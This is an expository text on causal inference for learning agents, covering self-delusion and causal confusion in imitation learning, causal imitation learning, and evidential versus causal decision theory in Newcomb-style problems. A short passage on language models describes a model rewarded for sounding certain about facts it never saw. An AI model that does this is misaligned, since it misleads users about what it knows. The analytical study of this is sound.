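The gambler needs to consider her inclination because she does not know what causes it. Schulte and Poupart accept that people can lack this knowledge, and note that this raises deep questions about free will and intentionality. They doubt that computer programs often lack it. They argue that a program's interface defines its possible inputs and therefore the causes of its outputs. An online learner has access to its own program, so the causes of its decisions are unlikely to be hidden from it. The argument resembles the "tickle defence" in decision theory, which also relies on an agent's knowledge of its own inclinations.

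This reply does not require the agent to understand its own decisions. A neural network may respond to blinking lights in a camera image without any engineer noticing. If its value estimates condition on the whole image, they also condition on the lights. The gambler could solve her problem in the same way. One of the NIPS reviewers remarked that in reality the lights and the drunkenness would be observable, and a gambler who kept separate results for each combination of the two would learn to win with probability 0.45 without considering her inclination.

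The reply requires every internal state that influences the action to count as observed, and a state does not count as observed just because it is stored somewhere in the program. In the T-maze, for example, the agent's memory of the cue was a hidden cause when value estimates used only the view of the junction. Conditioning on the intended turn would have corrected those estimates, just as conditioning on the intended action corrected the partial models of Rezende and colleagues.

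A program's output may have causes that are not among its declared inputs. Suppose a robot has a time limit for planning. Half the time its processor is overloaded, so the planner runs out of time and the robot defaults to a fast route. Otherwise it plans a slow one. Overload also delays the brakes, so the fast route succeeds 40% of the time under overload and 90% otherwise, while the slow route succeeds 70% of the time in both cases. The robot succeeds 55% of the time if it follows its intended route, and 70% if it always takes the slow route, which is the better fixed choice. It would succeed 80% of the time if it did the opposite of what it intended, because intending to take the fast route is a sign of overload. Recording the processor load would work equally well, but an engineer who looked only at the declared inputs would not think to do so.

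Schulte and Poupart's reply also doesn't cover systems in which a person makes the initial choice. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a shop manager decides whether to restock, and hidden factors influence both her decision and the reward. Following her intention gives an expected reward of 0.1 at each step, while reversing it gives 0.9. A program that replaced her and used only the stock level would lose the information in her decision, even if nothing about the program itself were hidden. Bareinboim and colleagues call a program "semi-autonomous" if it takes her intention as an input, and they develop a planning method for when it can consult her only a limited number of times.

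## Acting from a model learned on someone else's actions

Like the program that replaced the shop manager, a program that learns by imitation may lack information that guided the person it copies. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, trains a model to predict an expert's action in each recorded situation, then samples the model's own actions from those predictions. The model may predict the expert well and still act badly, because once it starts acting, the past actions in its history are its own rather than the expert's.

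*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls the resulting error self-delusion. The model treats an action it generated as evidence about facts that only the expert knew. The paper's example is an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that it's tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. The sentence "cheeseburgers are on the menu" is good evidence about the menu when restaurant staff wrote it, but only a guess when the model generated it.

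### The prize-or-frog problem

In Ortega and colleagues' smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

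Both predictions about the expert are correct. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

Now let the model choose. It picks each box with probability 1/2, so in effect it tosses a coin. If it conditions on its choice of box 1, the same formula makes it certain that the prize is there, and it would have been equally certain about box 2. But a coin toss carries no information about the boxes, so P(θ | do(a)) is still 1/2. The two predictions are therefore

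P(prize | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(prize | θ, a) = 1/2.

The location of the prize is a confounder, as the player's health was for the hockey coach.

The correction depends on the direction of the arrow between θ and a. Suppose a magician always moves the prize into whichever box the player opens. Choosing box 1 then puts the prize in box 1, so the model should assign probability 1 to the prize being there. Records of the two games look the same, so the model can't learn from them which calculation to use.

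Ortega and colleagues find the same fault in goal-conditioned planning, where a program assumes that it will reach a goal and computes which actions usually lead there. In this example, every recorded game ends with the prize, so assuming success doesn't help the program choose a box. They argue more generally that choosing a goal is itself an action, and that conditioning on it produces false information about hidden facts.

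### Past actions as interventions

When there are several decisions, a false belief formed at one step affects the next. Ortega and colleagues' rule is to draw the next action from

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1), …, do(a_t), o_1, …, o_t),

so that past observations count as evidence and the model's own past actions count as interventions. After one action and one observation, the two ways of updating a belief about θ are

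conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The conditional and causal updates on θ differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. The expert's actions are useful evidence about θ, so the model includes this factor when the expert acts, but it has to leave the factor out when it chose the action itself.

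Ortega and colleagues apply this to a bandit with five arms, one of which is best. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it with probability 0.6, and picks each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model starts with a belief of 0.2 that each arm is the best, tries arm 3 and gets no reward.

| | Prior | Expert would pick arm 3 | Arm 3 pays nothing | Weight when conditioning | Weight when intervening |
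|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Each other arm is best | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Conditioning gives arm 3 a probability of 0.030/(0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33, while intervening gives it 0.05/(0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08. The failure should lower arm 3's probability, but the model that conditions on its own choice raises it. That model then picks arm 3 again with probability 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the model that intervenes.

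With conditioning, each further failure makes the error worse. An unrewarded pull of arm 3 multiplies its odds against any other arm by 6 for the choice and by 1/3 for the result, so the odds double. With intervention, only the factor of 1/3 applies. After three failures in a row, the belief in arm 3 is 0.67 with conditioning and 0.009 with intervention.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method, in which arm 1 is the best arm. With conditioning, one run settled on arm 1, one picked arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, and one mostly picked arm 2. With intervention, all three runs picked arm 1 in eight or nine of the last ten rounds. Six short runs illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it causes failure.

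Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested this on the same kind of bandit in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They varied how often the expert errs and how often noise flips the feedback, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each combination. Their two learners differed only in whether they included the factor P(a | θ). The learner without this factor matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner with it succeeded in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. In one failing case, it picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. It was right a fifth of the time, the same rate as guessing.

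A short calculation suggests why the boundary is sharp. Suppose the conditioning learner is nearly sure of a wrong arm. If it imitates the expert from the five-arm example, it picks that arm 60% of the time and the best arm 10% of the time. Each pick adds log 6, or 1.79, to the log-odds of the arm picked. The choices alone therefore push the learner towards the wrong arm by (0.6 − 0.1) × 1.79 = 0.90 per round. Feedback pushes it back towards the best arm by

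0.7 × (1 − 2ε) × log((1 − ε)/ε)

per round, where ε is the probability that noise flips the feedback. In Ortega and colleagues' example ε is 0.25, the push back is only 0.38, and the false belief grows. At ε = 0.1 the push back is 1.23 and the false belief fades. The break-even point is about 0.14.

When the expert makes more mistakes, the learner treats each choice as weaker evidence, which weakens the first push toward latching. Swamy and colleagues found that the conditioning learner coped with a wider range of feedback noise when the expert erred more often, so better demonstrations can make latching more likely.

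### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

In the bandit we can simply delete the factor P(a | θ), because we have the formula. A neural network trained on records learns a single function from histories to actions, and nobody can pick out the factor and remove it. Ortega and colleagues' alternative is to change the training, with a procedure they call counterfactual teaching:

1. Draw the hidden fact and show it to the expert only.
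2. Have the learner predict the expert's next action and draw its own action from that prediction.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in the same situation, and penalise the learner according to how little probability it gave to the answer.
4. Carry out the learner's action, discard the expert's answer, and add the learner's action and its result to the history.

The learner never sees the hidden fact, so the actions in these histories depend only on earlier parts of the history and on fresh randomness. The history is therefore action-sufficient, and ordinary conditional predictions from it are also interventional. For example, among training runs in which the learner first tries arm 3 without reward, arm 3 is best in 8% and the expert recommends it in 14%. A learner that matches these frequencies has the correct policy without any causal calculation.

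An older imitation method, DAgger, collects data in much the same way, by asking an expert to label the situations that the learner reaches. It was designed to stop learners drifting into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. Ortega and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas a hidden fact causes bias no matter how much data the learner has.

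#### Why fixed demonstrations are not enough

We can't answer the question in step 3 from a fixed set of records. Suppose a record shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the learner picks box 2 during training. The record doesn't show what happens after that choice. Switching to a record that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the expert opened box 2 only when the prize was there. Collecting more records doesn't fix this, because whichever box the learner picks, every matching record has the prize in that box.

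Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about the hidden fact, but leave open how to build these into training. A weak assumption is sometimes enough. In 20 rounds of the bandit, the expert picks the best arm 12 times on average and each of the other arms twice. An analyst who assumes the best arm stays the same throughout could label most records correctly, estimate the probabilities in the table and leave out the factor for self-chosen actions. The assumption has to come from outside the data, as the magician's version of the box game shows.

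Swamy and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, but in one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving behavioural cloning the last five steps of history should have helped it infer the target, but it performed worse on average. DAgger showed no sharp decline with the same history and eventually predicted the expert's actions better. Each method had only four runs, but the result agrees with their theory. Their guarantee for learners that act during training depends on the error that remains in the long run. Their guarantee for cloning depends on the sum of all errors, including the early ones, and they prove that the loss is that large in some problems.

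#### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion requires a fact that influenced the expert's actions but is hidden from the learner. Otherwise, the factor P(a | θ) doesn't distort the learner's beliefs. The factor also matters little if observations reveal the fact early. Suppose a label on the bandit leads the model to assign probability 0.99 to arm 1 being best, and it then tries arm 2 without reward. That probability becomes 0.988 if the model conditions on its own action and 0.992 if it treats the action as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues expect the factor to matter little in many practical tasks, because the observations are rich enough to identify the task.

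### Experts who see more than the imitator

A learner can discover the bandit's hidden fact from feedback because it stays the same for the whole episode, but it can't do this when a hidden fact matters for only one decision. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) examines when an imitator can still do as well as the expert in the second case. The imitator doesn't see the reward, so it can't check its own performance.

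The paper's main example is the drone footage that leaves out tail lights. In a simplified version, the traffic situation Z, the tail light L and the acceleration X each have two values, 0 and 1. The right choice is X = 1 when Z and L are equal and X = 0 otherwise, and it earns a reward of 1, while the wrong choice earns 0. The driver sees both Z and L and always chooses correctly. For either value of Z, the light is on half the time, so the footage shows drivers choosing each acceleration half the time. An imitator that reproduces these frequencies exactly chooses correctly only half the time, so its average reward is 0.5.

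Zhang and colleagues prove that behavioural cloning works if the imitator sees every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden variable affects both the action and something else. This is close to action sufficiency, applied to copying actions instead of estimating their effects. They also prove that an imitator that sees less can reproduce the expert's distribution of rewards if some set of its observations blocks every back-door path between the action and the reward. It does this by copying the expert's action frequencies given that set. If no such set exists, no policy computed from the records is guaranteed to reproduce that distribution in every environment with that causal graph. The tail light could safely stay hidden, for example, if it affected how people drive but not the reward.

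The condition sometimes requires the imitator to ignore things it can observe. In a second driving example, the imitator also observes whether a car on the left brakes. The hidden tail light and the weather both affect this braking, and the weather also affects the reward. The braking is therefore a collider, like the commentator's prediction in the hockey example. In a test on synthetic data, an imitator that ignored the braking almost exactly reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards, with a total difference of 0.002. The difference was 0.29 for an imitator that used all its observations.

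### Corrections and bounds from a fixed record

Imitation can still be possible when the graphical condition fails, because the frequencies in a particular record may contain enough information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden variable affects both the action and the reward, but the action affects the reward only through an intermediate variable that the imitator observes. The expert succeeds 82% of the time. An imitator that copied the expert's action frequencies would succeed about 70% of the time, but one that always took a particular action would match the expert. The imitator can work this out by combining the effect of the action on the intermediate variable with the effect of that variable on the reward. If the records leave out the reward, another observed variable can sometimes stand in for it, provided that the action affects the reward only through that variable.

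*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a method that corrects for noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. For example, a gust of wind might disturb both a drone's position and the control input recorded for its pilot. A model that predicts the input from the position will mistake some of the wind's effect for the pilot's policy. The drone's earlier positions influence its present position but are independent of a gust that has just begun, so they can serve as what statisticians call instruments. The part of the present position that they predict is free of the new gust, and the model can learn the pilot's policy from that part. In simulated continuous control tasks, the method outperformed earlier causal imitation methods. It would fail if the noise lasted long enough to affect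 the earlier positions too.

When no correction is available, a record can still limit how large or small a causal probability might be. Whenever the expert took action a, the record shows what a led to. In all other cases a might have succeeded always or never. So for a success y,

P(y, a) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(y, a) + 1 − P(a).

In the five-arm bandit, someone who doesn't know which arm is best sees the expert pick arm 1 in 20% of first rounds and get a reward in 55% of those. The bounds on the interventional probability of reward are 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 and 0.11 + 0.8 = 0.91. The true value is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35, which lies within the bounds, but the conditional estimate of 0.55 is much too high.

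These bounds require no assumptions about the confounder, but they are often too wide to show which action is better. Their width is 1 − P(a), and more data of the same kind won't reduce it. They are even wider for sequences of actions. The expert picks arm 1 in both of the first two rounds only 8% of the time, so the bounds on the result of doing so are 0.92 apart. The bounds help most when the expert nearly always took the same action, or when the upper bound for one action is below the lower bound for another, so that a learner can discard the worse one before trying anything.

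An imitator may also be able to outperform the expert. Bareinboim and colleagues describe conditions under which an imitator can consistently do at least as well as the expert by combining a causal graph with partial knowledge of the reward function's form.

### The brake light

An imitator can also go wrong when it sees everything the expert sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it fits the training data well but doesn't drive well. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked also fits the data well, but it learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

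For example, suppose a record of 10,000 video frames contains 10 stretches of braking, each 50 frames long, and a light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 99.8% accurate. A network that looks for pedestrians but misjudges 1% of the frames would score worse. But a car driven by this rule would never start braking, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

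Here the network can observe every cause of the driver's action, so cloning should work according to Zhang and colleagues' result. But that result assumes exact knowledge of how the driver acts in every situation. The record contains only 10 frames in which the driver should brake and the light is off, and a network can ignore them with almost no increase in training error. Once the network is driving, it is in that situation every time it needs to start braking. More data on the start of braking would help here, unlike in the example of the prize and the frog, where more records of the same kind never help.

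De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to what the imitator saw. The imitators then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or never reached it. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving study by Wang and co-authors in which a network that received the car's past path predicted human driving better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied a lot between tests, but the network that received the past path also did worse on distance driven and number of human interventions.

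To find out which variables the expert uses, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can imitate from any subset of the variables. They compare subsets either by asking the expert about situations where the resulting policies disagree or by running the policies and measuring their total reward. In the two control tasks, tens of episodes of running the policies brought performance close to that of an imitator without the misleading variable. In the Atari games, running the policies helped but querying the expert did not. The method works best when each variable is either a cause of the action or irrelevant to it. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the variables in one control task so that each mixed causes with irrelevant information, rewards fell.

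*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where the previous action misleads the imitator, and proposes a correction that doesn't require the imitator to act during training. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such corrections can have strong guarantees. They argue that preventing errors from compounding requires interaction with the environment, so success in simulation may not carry over to real tasks.

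*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes both self-delusion and the brake-light problem to hidden noise. In the driving example, the noise is a road hazard that makes the expert brake and also turns on the light. This captures the correlation, but the two problems need different remedies. If the camera shows the hazard, the imitator already has the information it needs and has to learn to use it, whereas the information needed in the prize-or-frog problem is missing.

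### Learning to experiment from records

If a learner can't safely copy an expert who knows more, it might copy one who starts out equally ignorant and finds things out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained imitators on records of an expert who faced a new system of five linked variables in each episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E during training, but in the tests the best way to raise E was through D.

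The imitators did their own experiments on the new systems and earned close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the best policy more closely than they matched policies based on correlations or simple rules such as repeating the experiment that had given the highest value. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five relevant ones, and the imitators limited their experiments to these, even for combinations that were absent from training.

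Lampinen and colleagues present this as complementing Ortega and colleagues' argument that demonstrations alone can't in general train an agent to imitate an expert. The two results are compatible because the expert in the five-variable task learned how the system behaved from experiments that appear in the record. Apart from the random choice of where to start, its actions depended only on what the imitator could also see, so the history was action-sufficient. An expert that already knew the system would have skipped the experiments, and its records would have contained no strategy for learning how the system behaved.

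Explanations can supply some of the missing information. In another task, the agent has to pick the object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, whichever is relevant. In one version, the rewarded object in training was unique in all three respects, so the agent could not learn from actions and rewards which one mattered. Imitators that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each respect, and the same held for colour and texture.

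#### Language models

A language model's training text contains many records of people who knew things that aren't in the text. Ortega and colleagues apply their rule to conversations by treating the user's words as observations and the model's own words as interventions. Only the user's words are evidence about what the user knows or wants. The same word can come from either source, so the model has to learn to respond to it differently depending on who produced it. They also warn that adding a model's output to its later training data would reinforce its existing errors, because the output would look like independent evidence.

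Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the unique-object task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next word. In the prompt's four worked examples, the relevant feature was always one of two, and in the test it was the third. The model could apply the experimental strategy to the new feature only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The study tested one model with three prompts per condition. Each experiment's result showed whether the tested feature was the relevant one, so the task belongs to the favourable case in which observations reveal the hidden fact. It provides little evidence about conversations like the one about the menu, where the model's only source is the person it is talking to.

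Many deployed language models are also trained on their own outputs, for example through reinforcement learning from human ratings. Lampinen and colleagues expect such models to develop more robust causal strategies than those trained only on records. One reason to agree is that these models, like online learners, learn from the results of their own actions. The advantage is smaller if the training only rewards text that resembles what an informed person would have written, because the model can then get a high rating by sounding certain about a menu it has never seen.

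## Evidential and causal decision theory for learning agents

Philosophers disagree about whether it is always a mistake to treat one's own action as evidence about hidden facts. In evidential decision theory, a rational agent ranks acts by their conditional expected utility, so it does treat its act as evidence. In causal decision theory, it ranks them by their interventional expected utility:

evidential value of a = Σ_e P(e | a) u(e)

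causal value of a = Σ_e P(e | do(a)) u(e),

where u(e) is the utility of outcome e. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the difference to a hidden state s that influences the act and the outcome. Evidential theory weights each state by P(s | a) and causal theory by P(s), just as the two probabilities of a goal differed only in how they weighted the player's health. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same split in terms of decision tables, whose states should be independent of the acts. If we require probabilistic independence we get evidential theory, and if we require causal independence we get causal theory.

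In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. A causal agent takes both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

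The evidential agent looks worse in the toxoplasmosis problem, where a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but people with the parasite do it more often. An evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten because petting it would be evidence of having the parasite, although refusing doesn't affect whether the agent has it.

### The tickle defence

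Instead of the parasite, an older version of this problem has a genetic lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. In *Smoking Lesion*, smoking and cancer are uncorrelated once we know whether the lesion is present. Evidential theory seems to imply that people should not smoke, even if they would enjoy it and it would do them no harm.

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that a lesion can influence a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent already feels the desire to smoke (the "tickle"), smoking gives her no further information about the lesion.

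Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have the lesion. The desire to smoke is felt by 160 of them and by 160 of the other 800. People with the desire smoke 90% of the time and people without it 10% of the time:

| | With lesion | Without lesion | Share with lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, smokes | 144 | 144 | 50% |
| Desire, does not smoke | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| No desire, smokes | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| No desire, does not smoke | 36 | 576 | 6% |

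Overall, 42% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 8% of non-smokers. But someone who feels the desire has a 50% chance of having the lesion whether she smokes or not.

The desire is the only direct cause of smoking here, apart from noise, so it forms an action-sufficient observation set. Schulte and Poupart's lemma for such sets then gives P(cancer | desire, smoke) = P(cancer | desire, do(smoke)). An evidential agent who observes her desire therefore ranks the two acts as a causal agent does.

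This helps defenders of evidential theory such as Arif Ahmed, who considers it simpler and wants to keep it unless causal theory is shown to give better recommendations. If the tickle defence works, the smoking lesion doesn't show that causal theory's recommendations are better. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* also questions whether the case is a good test, and describes the lesion as making people enjoy smoking.

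The defence fails if the agent does not know her own desires, or if the lesion bypasses them, for example by making her hand reach for a cigarette after she has decided against it. An evidentialist can reply that this movement is not the choice she was deliberating about, but that reply doesn't help an agent who misjudges her own motives. Some philosophers accept that the two theories agree for agents with perfect introspection, but still distinguish the theories because they want a theory of rational choice to cover other agents too.

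### Robots that do not know what they like

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* raises a different problem with the original case. If everyone were an evidential agent, nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion to deter them. The statistics have to come from people who choose in some other way, and an agent who applies those statistics to herself is like an offline learner.

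Demski repairs the case by removing the agents' self-knowledge. Half of a population of robots love smoking and assign it a utility of +10. The other half assign it −1 because of the expense. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot assigns −100 to being destroyed. Each robot uses its utility function to make decisions, but the part that holds its beliefs has no access to that function or to the calculation. The robots occasionally smoke at random, so all the conditional probabilities are defined.

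An evidential smoke-lover would refuse to smoke if smoke-lovers smoked much more often than other robots, because smoking would then be evidence that the hunter was coming. If both types smoked equally often, smoking would not be evidence of this, and every smoke-lover would start. The two options balance when smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, who smoke only at random. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, so smoking has an evidential value of 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50 for a smoke-lover. Abstaining has nearly the same value, because about half of the robots that abstain are smoke-lovers. Evidential smoke-lovers therefore hardly ever smoke. Causal smoke-lovers would smoke, because each gains 10 by smoking and the hunter destroys them whether or not they smoke.

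Demski concedes that these robots are badly designed. One reader argued that the fault is an inconsistent calculation, in which the smoke-lover allows that it may dislike smoking but counts smoking as +10 even then. The reader also built a case in which causal theory does worse. Robots no longer mind being destroyed, and smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that is about to be destroyed but −90 to one that survives. Other robots never want to smoke, so a robot that chooses to smoke must be a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy. The evidential value of smoking is therefore 10, but a causal smoke-lover that gives itself a 1/2 chance of being a smoke-lover computes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains.

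Another reader defended the causal answer by retelling the story with a magic sword that helps good people and curses evil ones. Nobody knows which kind they are. Someone who cannot introspect is right to leave the sword alone if she thinks she may well be evil. Someone who can introspect might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it, conclude that she is good, and take it. That feeling is a tickle, and once she takes it into account, taking the sword is the right choice under both theories.

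Demski's essay suggests a general view that fits these examples. Ideal agents could condition on every input to their decisions, so evidential and causal decision theory would agree. Agents who cannot do this get misleading conditional probabilities, and causal decision theory removes the links that conditioning on the missing inputs would have blocked. But removing a link also discards information, which is why the causal smoke-lover in the second case and the gambler who ignores her inclination both do worse than they could.

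In the discussion, Demski proposed a rule for two-way choices that keeps this information. The agent treats the act as evidence, then compares its value with the counterfactual value of the opposite act under the same hidden circumstances. Under this rule, the smoke-lover smokes in both cases, with a gain of 10 in each. Demski called the rule contrived and noted that the argument for it assumes what it is meant to establish, that smoke-lovers are the ones who smoke.

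### Newcomb's problem for a learner

A learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly can estimate the value of each act from experience. Its estimates depend on how the predictor works. The figures below are calculated from stated assumptions and are not experimental results. Let p be the probability that the learner's policy takes one box.

Suppose first that the predictor knows p and makes its own independent random draw, predicting one box with probability p. The learner's draw then tells it nothing about the prediction, and in data from a single policy the conditional and causal values agree:

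one box: $1,000,000 × p

two boxes: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every p. But a policy earns

p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000p

dollars per round on average, which is highest at p = 1. The policy that always takes one box earns $1,000,000, and the policy that always takes both earns $1,000.

An evidential agent that knows its own p therefore prefers two boxes here, just as a causal agent does. Its knowledge of p plays the role of the tickle. The policy is the only cause of the agent's act apart from a random draw that affects nothing else, so once the agent knows p, the act gives no further evidence about the prediction.

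Now suppose the predictor also reads the seed of the learner's random number generator and so predicts every act correctly. The learner always finds $1,000,000 when it takes one box and $1,000 when it takes both. The causal values differ from these payoffs because the seed is a common cause of the act and the prediction. Imposing an act would mean overriding the program after the predictor had read the seed, so the box would still be full with probability p, and taking both boxes would again be worth $1,000 more. Recording the seed would make the observation set action-sufficient, but there would be no overlap because each seed leads to only one act.

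In a third case, the predictor again draws independently, but the learner pools equal amounts of data from two versions of its policy, p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. Nine-tenths of its one-box choices come from the first version, when the box is usually full, and nine-tenths of its two-box choices come from the second, when it is usually empty. Its estimates are

one box: 0.9 × $900,000 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $820,000

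two boxes: 0.1 × $901,000 + 0.9 × $101,000 = $181,000.

The policy version is a confounder, as in other pooled data. Separating the versions restores the $1,000 advantage of two boxes in each.

With p = 1/2 in the first two cases, the causal values are the same in all three:

| | Conditional, one box | Conditional, two boxes | Causal, one box | Causal, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
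| Predictor reads the seed | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Pooled versions | $820,000 | $181,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

With either predictor, the policy p = 1 earns $999,000 more per round on average than p = 0, but the causal value of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than that of taking only the opaque box. The act comes after the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty, whereas the policy also affects how often the predictor fills it. If the learner raises p by 0.01, it loses an average of $10 per round by taking the second box less often, but gains $10,000 because the opaque box is full more often. A learner with correct causal values for its acts may therefore fail to find the best policy.

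Schwarz draws a related distinction between choosable and implementable plans in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all possible plans, and implementable if it would be rational to carry out each step when the time comes. With the independent predictor, a causal agent that could choose its policy before the predictor acted would choose p = 1, but it could not rationally implement that policy one round at a time.

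#### Repeating what has worked

A simple learner repeats whatever has earned the most, without working out causal values. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that this leads to evidential choices when the agent faces a series of similar problems. He calls the proof trivial but the result surprising to many people. In the seed-reading case, taking one box has always paid $1,000,000, so the learner keeps doing it.

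Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) had already applied unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. They reported that the algorithms reached the maximum expected utility solution, which in the usual presentation of the problem means taking one box.

The predictor need not be perfect. Taking one box has the higher conditional value whenever the predictor forecasts each act correctly with probability above 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about stakes. They suggest that people create similar problems when they judge a partner's faithfulness or an employee's trustworthiness, and that a predictor with access to a program's source code could do much better than people can.

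The result also depends on who gives the reward. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected value of the agent's act. This setup involves two decision theories, the agent's and the overseer's. In a version where the overseer sees the agent's choice but not the contents of the opaque box, she can score acts by their causal or conditional expected value. If she uses causal value, taking both boxes always scores $1,000 more for a given belief about the opaque box, so an agent that repeats what scored well learns to take both. If she uses conditional value, the agent learns to take one.

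Demski argued in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post since replaced by a later version of the argument, that a bookmaker can exploit a causal agent whenever its causal and conditional expectations differ. For example, the bookmaker could trade a ticket that pays $100 if the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is full. Before deciding, an agent that trusts the seed-reading predictor thinks the ticket is worthless and will sell it for $1. If the agent is about to take both boxes and believes the opaque one is full with probability 1/2, it will buy the ticket back for $40. It then loses $39, and if the bookmaker cancels both trades whenever the agent takes one box, the agent can never win. A bookmaker can't exploit an agent with an action-sufficient observation set this way, because the agent's two expectations are equal.

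### Ratifiable policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a general account of environments that respond to the agent's policy. They define a Newcomblike decision process as a Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Their version of Newcomb's problem uses the independent predictor. They consider this predictor more realistic for AI than one that forecasts individual acts, because outsiders who know a program's action probabilities from its source code may still be unable to foresee its random draws. If the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

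Their practical example is a self-driving car that chooses each day, at random, between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked and treat it the same either way, so the trial correctly measures the effect of one day's careful driving. It might show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the slower journeys. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully and people know it, they may cut in front of its cars, which lengthens journeys and removes some of the safety benefit.

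Let q_π(a) be the expected reward for action a while the agent follows policy π. Bell and colleagues call π strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest q_π. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has the higher expected reward under every policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both. That policy also has the lowest expected reward of any policy.

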